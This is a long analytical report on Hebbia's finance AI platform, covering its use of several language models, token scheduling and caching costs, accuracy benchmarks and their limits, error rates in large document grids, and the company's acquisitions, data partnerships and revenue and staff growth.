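Hebbia mostly uses other companies' models and gives them different jobs. OpenAI's *Hebbia’s deep research automates 90% of finance and legal work*, a customer story from about March 2025, describes Matrix using three OpenAI models at once. o1 handled difficult reasoning, GPT-4o did general processing, and smaller models did narrow tasks. Hebbia has also offered open models, which anyone can download and run. In Sacra's *Fireworks AI customer at Hebbia on serving state-of-the-art models with unified APIs*, an interviewee recalled using the hosting company Fireworks AI to offer DeepSeek and Llama models because customers wanted them.

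The same interviewee said that Hebbia had little interest in fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. But in April 2026 Hebbia moved its chat and research products to a model fine-tuned for financial and legal work. By September customers could also choose Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, according to Hebbia's *What's New* (2026).

Hebbia needs a scheduler to run this many requests because model providers limit how many tokens a customer can use per minute. Its scheduler, Maximizer, groups copies of the same model from different providers. If a part of the software needs 50,000 tokens on GPT-4o, it sends Maximizer a request with a priority level, and urgent requests go first. Maximizer waits until enough capacity is free, then returns the copy to use, which might run at OpenAI or on Microsoft's cloud. Hebbia's total capacity was about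 1 million tokens a minute in late 2023 and more than 450 million on popular models during 2024. Reading 300 million tokens would have taken five hours at the earlier rate and takes 40 seconds at the later one, if nobody else is using the system.

Matrix can also move a customer's workflow to the best available model when a new one comes out, so the customer doesn't have to rebuild the workflow. This is hard to reconcile with Hebbia's claim that the same question always gets the same answer. A grid can guarantee that every contract gets the same questions in the same format, but a new model may interpret an ambiguous clause differently from the old one.

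### What do 10,000 cells cost?

Suppose a buyer has 500 contracts of 30,000 tokens each and asks 20 questions about each one. The grid has 10,000 cells. A model that rereads the whole contract for every cell processes 300 million input tokens, while one that reads each contract once and answers all 20 questions together processes 15 million.

A third option is caching, in which the provider briefly stores the intermediate results a model computes as it processes text. If the next request begins with the same text, the model reuses those results, and the provider charges much less for that part. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's prices as $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens of stored text. Storing the text for five minutes costs 1.25 times the normal input price, or $10 per million tokens. With caching, the first question on every contract costs $150 (15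 million tokens at $10 per million), and the other 19 cost $57 (285 million at $0.20 per million), for a total of $207.

The table repeats the calculation for other models. The prices come from Anthropic for Claude Opus 5.5, from OpenAI's *Flagship models* for the two GPT-6.2 models, and from a separate OpenAI price list for GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model.

| Model | Fresh reading for every cell | Cached text, one question at a time | One reading for all 20 questions |
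|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $2,400 | $207 | $120 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $2,400 | $264 | $120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,200 | $132 | $60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $600 | $66 | $30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $30 | $4.73 | $1.50 |

Caching saves 84% to 91% in these examples, in line with Hebbia's statement that reusing text can cut the cost of processing it by up to 90%. If each of the 10,000 answers is 100 tokens long, they add 1 million output tokens, which cost another $40 on Fable 5.2. Models that reason at length before answering produce many more output tokens. These are list prices, which Anthropic halves for large batches of non-urgent work.

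Asking all 20 questions together is cheapest, but the model may miss some of them because it has to handle 20 tasks at once. Caching costs $87 more on Fable 5.2 and allows the model to answer one question at a time, which seems worth the extra money for a buyer checking 500 contracts.

The savings depend on scheduling. All the questions about a contract have to run within minutes of each other, before the stored text expires. They also have to go to the same provider, because providers do not share stored text. If Maximizer split the questions on each contract between two providers with the same prices, both would have to store every contract, and the total would rise from $207 to $354. Hebbia has to weigh the discount against the risk of waiting for a slow or overloaded provider.

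At these prices, a RAG system that retrieves 3,000 tokens per question would need 30 million tokens to fill the grid, which would cost $240 on Fable 5.2. Asking a single question about each contract would cost $12 with RAG and $120 with full reading. But each extra question adds more to the cost of RAG, so from the seventeenth question onwards, reading the full contract with caching is cheaper. Matrix users typically ask many questions about the same documents, so full reading suits them better than it would someone looking up one fact.

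Hebbia's actual costs probably fall between these examples. In its five-step method, a cheap model could do the first reading and an expensive one could write the answer from the selected parts. If GPT-6 Luna read everything for every question and Fable 5.2 then read a tenth of each contract, the input would cost $270 without caching. Hebbia says many of its subagents run well on older models.

Unless heavy users pay extra, Hebbia needs cheaper models for most of the reading. A user who ran this grid every week on Fable 5.2 would cost the company about $10,800 a year in input tokens even with caching, more than the starting price of a Professional seat. On GPT-6.2 Sol, the same work would cost about $3,400.

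### Tracing exposure to failing banks

In Sivulka's Silicon Valley Bank example, the relevant facts were in documents that nobody had organised for this purpose. In a grid like Matrix, the columns would show whether each document mentions a regional bank, whether the bank holds deposits or has made a loan, how much money is involved, and what happens if the bank fails. The manager could then sort the rows by amount and call the most exposed companies first.

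Hebbia has not published the questions its customers asked, the documents they used or what they found. Contrary Research dates Matrix's release to March 2024, a year after the collapse, so the customers must have used an earlier product or an early version of Matrix.

*Canoe in Action*, from another vendor, Canoe Intelligence, gives a better idea of the work involved. It describes how investors used Canoe's software during the same crisis to search audited accounts and cash flow notices for the names of Silicon Valley Bank and other banks. Some found a bank among a fund's holdings, and others found one in wiring instructions, which meant they might be about to send money to a failing bank.

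Much of this needs only a search for names. Reading helps when a document describes the exposure indirectly. For example, a loan agreement might require a company to keep all its cash with its lender but name the lender only on the first page. A search for the bank's name would find that page but might miss the requirement that puts the cash at risk.

Hebbia also works for private lenders, whose loans can involve a credit agreement, several amendments and a number of side letters, each hundreds of pages long. The lender wants a list of the covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as a limit on further debt. An amendment may change a covenant without repeating the original wording, so the software has to read the documents together to find the terms now in force. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), a customer story about Hebbia, reports that Matrix could already extract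 and summarise covenants with earlier Claude models. Hebbia is now using Claude Fable 5 to compare the covenants with current data on the borrower, flag risks and draft the review, which lenders used to pay outside firms to do.

### Max and the newer models

In August 2026 Hebbia launched Matrix 2.0 and Max, a rebuilt version of its chat product. A user asks Max a question, and it searches the firm's data, works through the problem and returns a report, a set of slides or a financial model. Users can also reach Max by email, which Hebbia's *Introducing Max* presents as a convenience for senior staff travelling between meetings. Hebbia offered Max to a few firms first.

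Max suits a single request from one person, while Matrix suits a team that wants the same questions answered about hundreds of companies or contracts. The two overlap more than they used to, since both can now produce memos, slides and models. Customers can also use Matrix inside Claude and ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools.

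Hebbia tests each new Claude model on its own financial tasks before adopting it. It had tested Claude Fable 5 by July 2026, and Anthropic reports that the model brought the largest accuracy gain Hebbia's researchers had recorded. The model also answered every part of long requests, while earlier models tended to skip some parts. Joe Renner, one of the researchers, thinks the model is better at understanding the evidence it finds, because its citations were about as accurate as before. Anthropic has an interest in publishing this praise because it makes Claude.

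### Why keep fixed steps?

Hebbia is adopting the Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, to assemble jobs from small, repeatable steps with checks between them, rather than giving a model the whole data room and letting it work out what to do. The second approach might seem simpler if models can now handle long requests, and Anthropic advertises that Claude Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents by itself.

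Divya Mehta, Hebbia's founding product manager, told Anthropic that dividing up the work still matters "no matter how brilliant the model is", because firms want to control which documents go into an analysis and how each step works. She gave the example of a pitch to a chief executive, for which a junior banker used to need two or three days to learn about the company, collect the figures and make the slides. Matrix now follows a fixed series of steps to produce the slides, a financial model and the background research in a couple of minutes.

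Sivulka also told Fortune (2026) that agents with bad instructions run up costs by calling themselves repeatedly to correct their own mistakes, which he described as "spending tokens on spending tokens". Fortune reports that nearly every executive at a UBS event for AI companies privately agreed. Sivulka's company sells an alternative, but the problem is real for anyone who pays by the token, and a fixed series of steps makes the bill easier to predict.

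Fixed steps also stop errors from building up. If a job has ten steps and a model gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes all ten without an error only 82% of the time. A check after each step can catch a mistake before later steps rely on it. In Hebbia's Matrix 2.0, a person has to sign off before the next step runs.

How much the sign-off helps depends on how carefully people check. At 30 seconds a cell, reviewing all 10,000 cells in the contract example would take about 83 hours, so a reviewer would have to check a sample or the answers that matter most. Fixed steps can also miss things nobody planned for. If a side letter contains an unusual promise that none of the 20 questions covers, the grid will leave it out, while an agent with more freedom might notice it. Splitting up work helps models keep track of it, but better models need that help less. They do little to weaken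 Mehta's argument, though, because a bank still has to explain to a client or a regulator how it reached a number.

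## How accurate is it?

Hebbia's best-known accuracy figure, 92%, comes from a test that the company's supplier described in only one sentence. Most of Hebbia's later tests compare language models with one another inside its own software. Outside testers have measured the models' accuracy but apparently not Hebbia's. In their tests, the best models usually find a fact in a document but still get many numbers wrong in long calculations based on the document.

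### The 92% figure

OpenAI reported in a customer story from about March 2025 that Hebbia, using OpenAI's o1 model, was 92% accurate on a set of legal and financial tasks, compared with 68% for an out-of-the-box RAG system. Hebbia therefore made a quarter as many errors.

OpenAI says the test included quantitative and qualitative tasks, but doesn't say how many there were, who graded the answers or what counted as correct. A score of 92% would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way with 50 tasks, and about 2.4 points with 500. A gap of 24 points is too large to be luck even with 50 tasks, so Hebbia very probably did beat the RAG system, though the 92% figure is less certain.

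OpenAI also doesn't say which language model the RAG system used. If it was an older one, part of the improvement came from o1 rather than from Hebbia's way of reading documents. Basic RAG was a weak baseline by 2025 anyway, because better retrieval methods already existed. Still, this seems to be the only published comparison between Hebbia and an alternative.

### What is "insightfulness"?

On 7 August 2025 Hebbia published a post about its tests of GPT-5, then OpenAI's new model. The tests included a measure Hebbia calls insightfulness, which is how far an answer goes beyond repeating the documents to point out risks, opportunities or other implications. Hebbia, which describes itself as OpenAI's leading research partner for financial analysis, reported that GPT-5 beat every other model it had tried.

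The details on accuracy come from a benchmark of more than 600 finance questions, which Hebbia divided into extraction (finding an exact number or quotation), summarization and reasoning. Finding a company's quarterly revenue would be extraction, while identifying what its managers struggled to answer on an earnings call would be reasoning.

Hebbia gave each model the same documents and asked it every question three times. Another language model then graded the summaries and the reasoning, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 on one criterion at a time. Hebbia averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the grader gave it, so an answer with a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5 scored 4.4. It repeated the whole process 50 times.

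Hebbia used a permutation test to decide whether one model had really beaten another. The test pools both models' scores, randomly reassigns them 10,000 times and counts how often the resulting gap is as large as the real one. Hebbia counted a win if that happened less than 5% of the time. By this standard, GPT-5 beat all its competitors on insightfulness, while most models tied on relevance and plausibility.

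GPT-5 did worse at extraction because it added details nobody had asked for and broke formatting instructions. The older GPT-4.1 scored close to 5 when asked to quote a passage word for word, a skill that matters more than insight for a grid full of numbers and contract terms.

Insightfulness is worth measuring because investors already have plenty of summaries, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. Hebbia also judged summaries and reasoning on plausibility, relevance, detail, coherence and conciseness, none of which directly tests whether an answer is true. A warning about a risk that a company doesn't face could be plausible, detailed and insightful. Hebbia says the automatic scores agreed strongly with those of former hedge fund analysts, but it doesn't report how many answers the analysts scored or how often they agreed.

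Hebbia acknowledges that a grader may favour answers written in its own style. It also ran hundreds of comparisons without correcting for their number. In 200 comparisons between equally good models, about ten would appear to show a real difference by chance. Repeating the questions 50 times shows how consistent a model is on those questions, but not how well it would do on different ones.

Hebbia's two accounts of the benchmark also conflict. The customer version ranks Claude 4 Opus and GPT-4.1 first at extraction, while the technical version ranks the Claude models in the middle. The customer version lists Gemini among the models tested, but the technical version says in one place that Hebbia left it out. The two accounts may describe different rounds of testing.

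Hebbia also tested GPT-5 with a trick question, asking for a financial model of Autoshop, a Norwegian company that does not exist. GPT-5 searched a database of listed Norwegian companies, inferred that the user probably meant AutoStore and corrected the name, as a good junior analyst would. This is only one example, though, and a model that guesses what the user meant will sometimes guess wrong.

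### The tests of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 was about 20% more accurate than an earlier model on Hebbia's test of answering questions and finding citations. This is a relative gain, such as a rise from 70% to 84%. The earlier model can have scored at most about 83%, since a 20% gain on anything higher would exceed 100%. Hebbia had reported 92% with o1 more than a year before, so this test was probably harder, and the two results are not comparable.

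Its citations hardly improved, so citation scores and answer scores measure different things, which matters for the next set of results.

OpenAI published those results on 20 November 2026 in *Hebbia sees improvements in financial research with GPT-6 Astra*. Hebbia had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. The model led the best alternative by 13.6 percentage points on "required source types cited", a measure of coverage. For example, a question about a company's debt might require its annual report, a credit agreement and the latest earnings call, and an answer that cited only the annual report would lose marks.

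A lead of 13.6 points could mean 60% against 46.4% or 98% against 84.4%, so it does not show how complete the answers were. Judging by its name, the measure also counts types of source rather than individual documents. If a loan had three amendments, an answer that cited only one might still get full marks.

Hebbia also found that 99.5% of the excerpts the model cited were relevant to the question. But a relevant excerpt doesn't necessarily support the answer. If someone asks whether a borrower may take on more debt, the clause that limits its debt is relevant even if the model has misread the limit or missed an exception two pages later.

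GPT-6 Astra met 97.9% of the applicable presentation requirements, 14.4 percentage points more than the best alternative. Hebbia's *Evaluating AI Agents* describes rules that may be similar, such as giving a chart a specific title of five to ten words and using a line chart for a continuous trend. Following such rules saves a banker time, but a slide that follows all of them can still contain the wrong numbers.

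In the same post, Hebbia explains how it tests its subagents. It writes artificial test cases, without using customers' data, and asks its in-house finance specialists to look for gaps. Software checks simple things such as missing fields, and language models mark everything else as pass or fail, one criterion at a time. Hebbia runs each case several times to separate consistent mistakes from occasional ones. It deliberately includes criteria that go beyond what a customer needs, so an agent that scores 60% may be doing its job well. This is useful for engineers, but it means customers cannot treat the scores as accuracy rates.

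The GPT-5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra tests help Hebbia choose between models, but they don't show whether a bank gets better answers from Hebbia than from using the same model directly. To find out, someone would have to give GPT-6 Astra the same questions and documents with and without Hebbia's software. The comparison has become more important since September 2026, when OpenAI announced its own finance product in *Introducing ChatGPT for Financial Services*.

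### How do the models do in outside tests?

Simple questions about company filings are no longer hard for AI systems. AllMind's *AI Financial Research Benchmarks*, a software vendor's guide, reports that in 2023 GPT-4-Turbo with retrieval answered 81% of 150 questions from FinanceBench, an early test of this kind, incorrectly or not at all. By May 2026 the best system in Wizwand's *Question Answering on FinanceBench N=150* scored 98.7% on a set of the same size.

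*Finance Agent v2*, a benchmark from the testing company Vals AI, is much harder. Andreessen Horowitz, which led Hebbia's round, announced in *investing in vals* that it had also invested in Vals AI. The benchmark has 927 questions, written to require the depth of a second- or third-year investment banking analyst. The published scores come from 450 questions that Vals AI keeps private so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

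Each model gets six tools, including a calculator and a search of SEC filings, and has up to two hours per question. Three other language models check the answer for particular facts. Some of these facts are "dealbreakers", and an answer that gets one wrong scores zero. Other answers can receive partial credit. Vals AI runs every model three times and averages the results.

On 9 June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash led with 57.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 56.3%. When only perfect answers counted, every model scored below 46%. Scores passed 70% on earnings and on general questions about filings, but fell to between 45% and 50% on adjusting accounts and comparing companies. No model scored above 23% on financial models or on the prices paid in past acquisitions.

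These results predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so newer models may well do better. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's o3 had the top score on the first version of the benchmark, at 48.3%. Vals AI has since made the questions harder, so the models have improved by more than the difference between the two scores.

A low score does not always mean a bad answer. One of Vals AI's example questions is whether the health insurer Centene had to pay its policyholders a rebate in 2020 or 2025. American insurers owe rebates when they spend too small a share of premiums on medical care. Vals AI's expected answer was that Centene owed nothing in either year. The model's answer was that Centene was above the threshold overall but had still paid rebates on some local plans, including $87.5 million in Missouri, because the rules apply to each state and plan separately. That answer failed the checks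 for both years and scored 60%, though a client might well have preferred it.

Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* is closer to a private equity analyst's daily work. Each AI model receives source files and must build a financial model that would take an expert at least five hours. It does each task twice, once by filling in a template and once from scratch. On 20 October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 ranked first among 77 models. The table shows scores out of 100 for Claude Fable 5.1 and four other models. The columns for numbers, formulas and presentation cover only the work done from scratch.

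| Model | Overall | Data-room summaries | Buyout models | Numbers | Formulas | Presentation | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 76.7 | 87 | 70 | 64 | 89 | 81 | $15.93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 75.9 | 85 | 69 | 64 | 89 | 82 | $11.02 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 75.2 | 85 | 69 | 62 | 88 | 77 | $11.80 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.7 | 79 | 62 | 60 | 89 | 87 | $5.83 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.5 | 76 | 59 | 60 | 85 | 80 | $0.14 |

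Nearly all the models did best on data-room summaries, where a mistake usually stays in one place. They did worst on valuations based on future cash flows and on models of leveraged buyouts, in which an investor buys a company mostly with borrowed money. Both are long chains of calculations, so one wrong input affects everything after it. Formulas also score much higher than numbers for this reason, since a formula can refer to the right cells and still produce a wrong result if one of those cells is wrong.

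GPT-6 Astra had the highest presentation score of all 77 models, which fits what Hebbia found. But it scored only 60 on numbers, no better than GPT-6 Luna, which cost 14 cents a task. Harvard's D3 research institute describes a similar pattern in a study that graded AI research agents on about 39 criteria per task. The agents were strong on presentation and had the most room to improve on factual accuracy. A polished memo is therefore weak evidence that its figures are right.

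Model ML, which also sells AI software to financial firms, found almost no difference in presentation between the leading models. In its September 2026 slide-making tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 80.88 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 80.79. Hebbia's 14.4-point lead may reflect different requirements or weaker alternatives.

### Questions about many documents

Hebbia's customers often compare hundreds of companies or contracts, which is harder than asking about one. Fin-RATE, which AllMind's guide covers, tested 17 models on SEC filings. Their accuracy was 14.35% lower on questions about several companies and 18.60% lower on questions about several periods than on questions about a single document.

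Model ML's results suggest that cheap models lose more accuracy when they have to find information across several documents instead of in one. GPT-6 Astra's score fell about 8 points, from 86.3 to 78.7, while the much cheaper Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell about 18, from 81.5 to 63.2. This supports a design like Hebbia's, which can use cheap models to read documents separately and a strong one to combine the results. However, Model ML sells software that chooses between models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the choice matters, and its tests may favour the tasks its own clients do.

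Accuracy also depends on the source of the data. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, reports a test in which agents built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got 500 financial questions. All three were more accurate with a structured financial database than with information from the web. The company that ran the test sells such a database, but the result is unsurprising because a database already labels each number with its company and period. Hebbia should also be more accurate when customers connect it to services such as S&P Capital IQ, though not when the answer is in a private contract.

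Newer models also decline to answer more often instead of giving a wrong answer. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester, measured the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model could not answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate was 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test covers answers from memory, and a model should invent less when it is given a document. Declining more often would still be useful in a grid, because an analyst can see a blank cell but may not notice an invented number.

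Hebbia could do better than these scores suggest. Vals AI gives every model the same basic tools, while Hebbia prepares the documents in advance and splits up the work. In a data room, the customer has already supplied the files, so the model doesn't need to find them on the web. Vals AI offers a separate set of 450 Finance Agent benchmark questions under license, and Hebbia or a large customer could run them through Matrix to test this.

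### How errors add up

A high accuracy rate can still leave many errors in a large grid. In the earlier example of 500 contracts and 20 questions, 92% accuracy would leave 800 of the 10,000 cells wrong, and 99% would leave 100. If the errors fell at random, about 94 contracts (19%) would have all 20 answers right at 92% accuracy, compared with about 409 (82%) at 99%.

If a job has 20 steps that each depend on the one before, an AI system that is 99% accurate per step gets all 20 right 82% of the time. At 92% accuracy per step, it does so only 19% of the time. This is why an AI system can answer individual questions about filings well and still fail to produce a usable buyout model.

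Errors tend to cluster, which makes some of them easier to find. A badly worded question can spoil a whole column, and a badly scanned contract can spoil a row. Checking ten cells in each of the 20 columns takes less than two hours at 30 seconds a cell, and will usually reveal a column full of errors. Scattered errors are much harder to find this way. If 100 of the 10,000 cells were wrong at random, the 200 checked cells would include only about two of them.

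Some errors also matter far more than others. Missing a change-of-control clause in the contract with the largest customer could change the price of the company, while a wrong notice period in a small supply contract hardly matters. A buyer could check every answer for the 50 most valuable contracts, which would take a little over eight hours, and only a sample of the rest.

### What source links can catch

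These times are short because Matrix links each answer to its supporting text. If a reviewer had to spend five minutes searching a contract for each answer, checking the whole grid would take more than 800 hours instead of 83.

Links to sources are most useful for catching mistakes in copying or reading. A reviewer who opens the source can usually see if the model has taken a figure from the wrong year, mixed up thousands and millions, or invented a contract term. Links also help when the model has correctly answered a slightly different question, such as reporting adjusted profit when the analyst wanted net profit.

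Omissions are much harder to catch, because a link leads only to text that the model found. Suppose 400 of the 500 contracts have a change-of-control clause and Matrix correctly finds 380 of them. It reports no clause in the other 120 contracts, including the 20 where it missed one. A reviewer can check the 380 positive answers in just over three hours by following the links. To find the 20 dangerous omissions, the reviewer would have to read all 120 remaining contracts, which would take 40 hours at 20 minutes each.

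A link can also lead to text that is correct but out of date. If a later amendment raised a borrower's debt limit, the original agreement would still appear to confirm the old limit. Links can't show that the seller left a document out of the data room.

Checking a calculation takes more than a link to its inputs. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) present 928 research tasks written by experts in *BIGFINANCEBENCH*. They argue that an answer is useful for a decision only if another analyst can check the source, period, accounting definition, assumptions and calculation. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Hebbia's rival Rogo, but the standard is reasonable for Hebbia too. A link may be enough to check the source and period, but to check the rest, the reviewer also needs to see the formulas and the reasons behind them.

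Good links could even make people less careful. Someone who has opened 50 relevant sources in a row may stop opening them, or may assume that a highlighted paragraph supports the answer because it is on the right subject. With 99.5% of excerpts relevant, readers will rarely see an irrelevant one that prompts them to check.

A firm can measure omissions by running Matrix on documents from an old deal that its lawyers reviewed by hand. If the lawyers found 60 change-of-control clauses and Matrix finds 57 of them, it has missed 5%. The lawyers may have missed some too, so the firm should check any extra clauses Matrix finds before counting them as mistakes.

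## What has Hebbia done since the round?

Since July 2024 Hebbia has bought a company that makes slides, opened offices in London and San Francisco, and narrowed its focus from office work in general to finance. Its recurring revenue has probably almost quadrupled, while its staff has grown far more slowly. The revenue growth is based on an outside estimate because Hebbia seems never to have published a total.

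### An acquisition, two offices and a technology chief

Almost a year after the round, on 26 June 2025, Hebbia announced, without giving a price, that it had bought FlashDocs, a start-up that Morten Bruun and Adam Khakhar had founded in 2024. FlashDocs' software turns a written request, or structured data from another program, into a slide deck. Other companies were already using it to make more than 10,000 slides a day.

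Matrix could already find and analyse information, but an analyst still had to turn the results into something a client or a committee would read. Hebbia promised that FlashDocs would let customers turn their research into branded PowerPoint decks in seconds. By October 2025 Hebbia had also released tools for producing Excel models and Word reports. The FlashDocs team was also meant to help build up Hebbia's API business. An API lets other programs use a product without a person opening it. Hebbia launched a new API in autumn 2026.

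Between August and October 2025 Hebbia announced that it was running GPT-5 through Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's service for using AI models on its cloud. This probably mattered more for sales than for the technology, since Hebbia had already been using OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud for some time. Danny Wheller, the Hebbia vice president, told Ballvé that security was the first thing buyers asked about, and most banks have already vetted Microsoft as a supplier. Hebbia continued to offer Claude alongside OpenAI's models.

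On 21 October 2025 Hebbia named Aabhas Sharma chief technology officer, in charge of engineering and product. Sharma had held the same post at Found, a financial company for self-employed people, which he joined as one of its first ten employees. Before that he led a team of 100 at the delivery company Postmates until Uber bought it. His background was in building engineering teams quickly rather than in AI research. That suited Hebbia, which planned to double its engineering, product and design staff within a year, according to NetNewsLedger's *Hebbia Expands to San Francisco, Appoints Aabhas Sharma as Chief Technology Officer*.

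Hebbia announced its San Francisco office on the same day, as a base for its engineers. Hebbia said it already knew many engineers in the area and wanted to recruit more of them and be near the AI laboratories. It had opened its London office shortly before, to be close to investors and bankers. By March 2026 Hebbia had tripled its team in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, more than doubled the number of account executives there, and hired Rob Huckin to run the region.

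Hebbia has spent on engineers, as it said it would, but also on sales. In June 2026 the jobs site TrueUp listed 34 openings at the company, including 13 for software engineers and 19 in marketing, sales and business development.

### Data partnerships

Hebbia has also connected its software to a growing number of outside data services. An analyst comparing a company for sale with its competitors needs figures from elsewhere because the data room mostly covers the company itself.

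By October 2025 Hebbia had added PitchBook's data on private companies, FactSet's market data and forecasts, and Third Bridge's transcripts of interviews with industry experts. It added Preqin's data on private investment funds in January 2026. In February Hebbia (2026) added credit ratings and research from Fitch Solutions, so a lender can now compare the loan terms in a data room with Fitch's commentary on the same borrower. In autumn 2026 Hebbia connected to Daloopa and Octus, which supply financial and credit data, and to Databricks, where many firms keep their own data. It also connected to Datasite, which hosts data rooms, giving deal teams direct access to the seller's files.

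Sacra considers these partnerships one of Hebbia's best defences, because a customer that has built its work around them will find it harder to leave. Sacra also calls them exclusive, but Hebbia's announcements do not support this. FactSet made its deal through a general programme for AI partners, and the Preqin connection is for customers of both companies, who presumably still pay Preqin separately. The connections save customers time, but other software companies can probably get much of the same data.

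### From knowledge work to finance

In July 2024 Hebbia presented itself as a product for nearly all office work. Sivulka named AI as one of seven technological revolutions, along with fire, agriculture and the wheel, and wrote that Hebbia would deliver on its promise to change how people work. Immerman praised the software's spread beyond finance to lawyers, consultants, the military and manufacturers. Built In Colorado's *Hebbia AI*, an old company profile from when Hebbia had about 90 employees, calls it "the AI interface for knowledge work".

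Hebbia narrowed its description of itself during 2025. It called itself the leading AI platform "for finance and law" when it announced the Third Bridge partnership. In the FlashDocs announcement it called itself "the AI platform for finance", but still mentioned legal and professional services firms. By 2026 Hebbia was inviting job applicants to "shape the future of finance", and Anthropic's *Financial services AI platform* listed it as a product for teams in banking, investing and advisory work.

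The customers Hebbia names have changed too. In June 2025 it named the private equity firm KKR, the insurer MetLife and the US Air Force. A few months later, in the Azure announcement, it named the asset manager BlackRock, the private equity firm Carlyle, and Centerview. In 2026, Built In NYC's *Hebbia AI* lists those three and KKR. The Air Force may still be a customer, but naming it no longer helps Hebbia sell to its main market.

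In an interview with Ballvé that probably dates from 2025, Wheller called the focus on finance and law "very intentional—at least for now". He explained that once Hebbia's software could work through whole documents instead of isolated passages, it suited customers who needed precise answers and would pay for them. A buyer doing due diligence, for example, wants to know whether a company's finance chief makes it a better or worse investment, not just who that person is. The evidence may be spread across many files.

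He also said that Hebbia wins customers by having former bankers and lawyers on its staff prepare templates for common jobs and help each customer adapt them. This favours specialisation, because a template for reading credit agreements can be reused at dozens of lenders, while a drug company would need different templates and people who understand drug research. Wheller said that life sciences and oil companies had shown interest, as had legal and finance departments at large corporations, and Hebbia hoped to serve them later.

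Hebbia had sensible reasons to narrow its focus to finance, but this was a change of plan. In 2024, Index Ventures wrote that the new money would help Hebbia expand into new industries. But when the San Francisco office opened, Hebbia claimed that its mission to help finance professionals had "always been clear".

Hebbia still sells to law firms. Ropes & Gray expanded its use of the software in August 2025 for setting up investment funds and working on deals. Seyfarth Shaw did the same for its deal lawyers in 2026, and Sacra reports that Seyfarth has processed more than 7 million pages. Both firms mostly use Hebbia for the kinds of transactions its financial customers work on, so they fit its new focus better than litigators would. By September 2026, the description of Hebbia on a16z's jobs board had also widened slightly to include professional services firms and Fortune 500 companies.

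### What does "40% of the largest asset managers" mean?

The table shows Hebbia's growth in revenue, share of asset managers and employees. The revenue figures after July 2024 are Sacra's estimates, and the shares of asset managers are Hebbia's own claims. The first employee count is an estimate based on the fivefold growth Hebbia announced with the round. The later counts are from Contrary Research in November 2024 and from TrueUp and Built In in June 2026.

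| Date | Annual recurring revenue | Employees | Share of the largest asset managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | $13 million | about 75 | 30% |
| End of 2024 | $17 million | 93 | – |
| June 2025 | – | – | over a third |
| End of 2025 | $30 million | – | over 40% |
| Summer 2026 | $48 million | 110 to 120 | – |

Hebbia still claimed "over 40%" in March 2026. Only the 2024 figure was defined, as a share of the fifty largest asset managers. If the later figures use the same list, Hebbia went from 15 of these firms to 20 or slightly more.

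A firm counts towards the 40% whether ten people use the software or a thousand. Ten of the cheaper Lite seats cost about $30,000 a year, and 500 Professional seats cost $5 million. Twenty firms could therefore bring in $600,000 or $100 million without changing the percentage. But even if the twenty firms paid all of Hebbia's estimated $48 million in revenue, they would average only 240 Professional seats each. They pay less than that, because Hebbia also sells to banks, law firms and smaller investors. Hebbia has not said whether a firm that is only testing the software counts as a user.

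The number of large asset managers among Hebbia's customers rose by about a third while revenue almost quadrupled, so most of the growth must have come from larger contracts with existing customers or from other kinds of customer. Larger contracts would be the better sign, because Hebbia starts with small teams and hopes to spread through a firm, but it has not published how much growth came from each.

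Hebbia's figures for its customers' assets under management are even less informative. In July 2024 SiliconANGLE reported that investment firms with $14 trillion in assets relied on the software, and in 2025 Hebbia gave a figure of more than $15 trillion. These totals include everything the firms manage. BlackRock alone manages more than $10 trillion, much of it in index funds, which buy shares from a fixed list and don't need analysts to read documents about each company.

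The amount of text Hebbia handles has grown fastest. In September 2025 Hebbia (2025) announced that it had processed 1 billion pages, up from 47 million a year earlier. NetNewsLedger reported that Hebbia had also recently processed more documents in one month than in its entire previous history. But if Sacra's estimates are right, revenue less than doubled while the page count rose 21-fold that year. Hebbia charges by the seat, so a customer that connects a huge archive adds millions of pages, which cost Hebbia money to process, without necessarily paying more.

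### Has the staff grown?

The counts in the table suggest that Hebbia's staff grew by 18% to 29% from November 2024 to June 2026. But *Hebbia AI*, from the jobs site Simplify, shows a fall of 3% over the two years to September 2026 and 8% in the last six months. If Hebbia had 110 employees in September 2026, a 3% fall would mean it had about 113 two years earlier, well above Contrary Research's count of 93. Simplify also still describes Hebbia's product as a browser extension, which it stopped being years ago, so the higher counts are more believable. A small drop since the spring is still possible, because none of the other counts is recent enough to rule it out.

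It is unclear whether Hebbia doubled its technical staff. Built In counted 40 people in product and technical jobs in June 2026, eight months after the plan became public, but Hebbia had not said how many it started with. If the team had grown from 20 to 40, that growth would account for most of the people the company had added since late 2024, leaving little room for the new sales staff in London.

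By any of these counts, Hebbia now brings in much more revenue per employee. With 110 to 120 people, ARR of $48 million is at least $400,000 per employee, compared with about $173,000 at the time of the round. Some of the increase goes to the companies that supply its language models, so it is not all profit.

### Revenue since 2024

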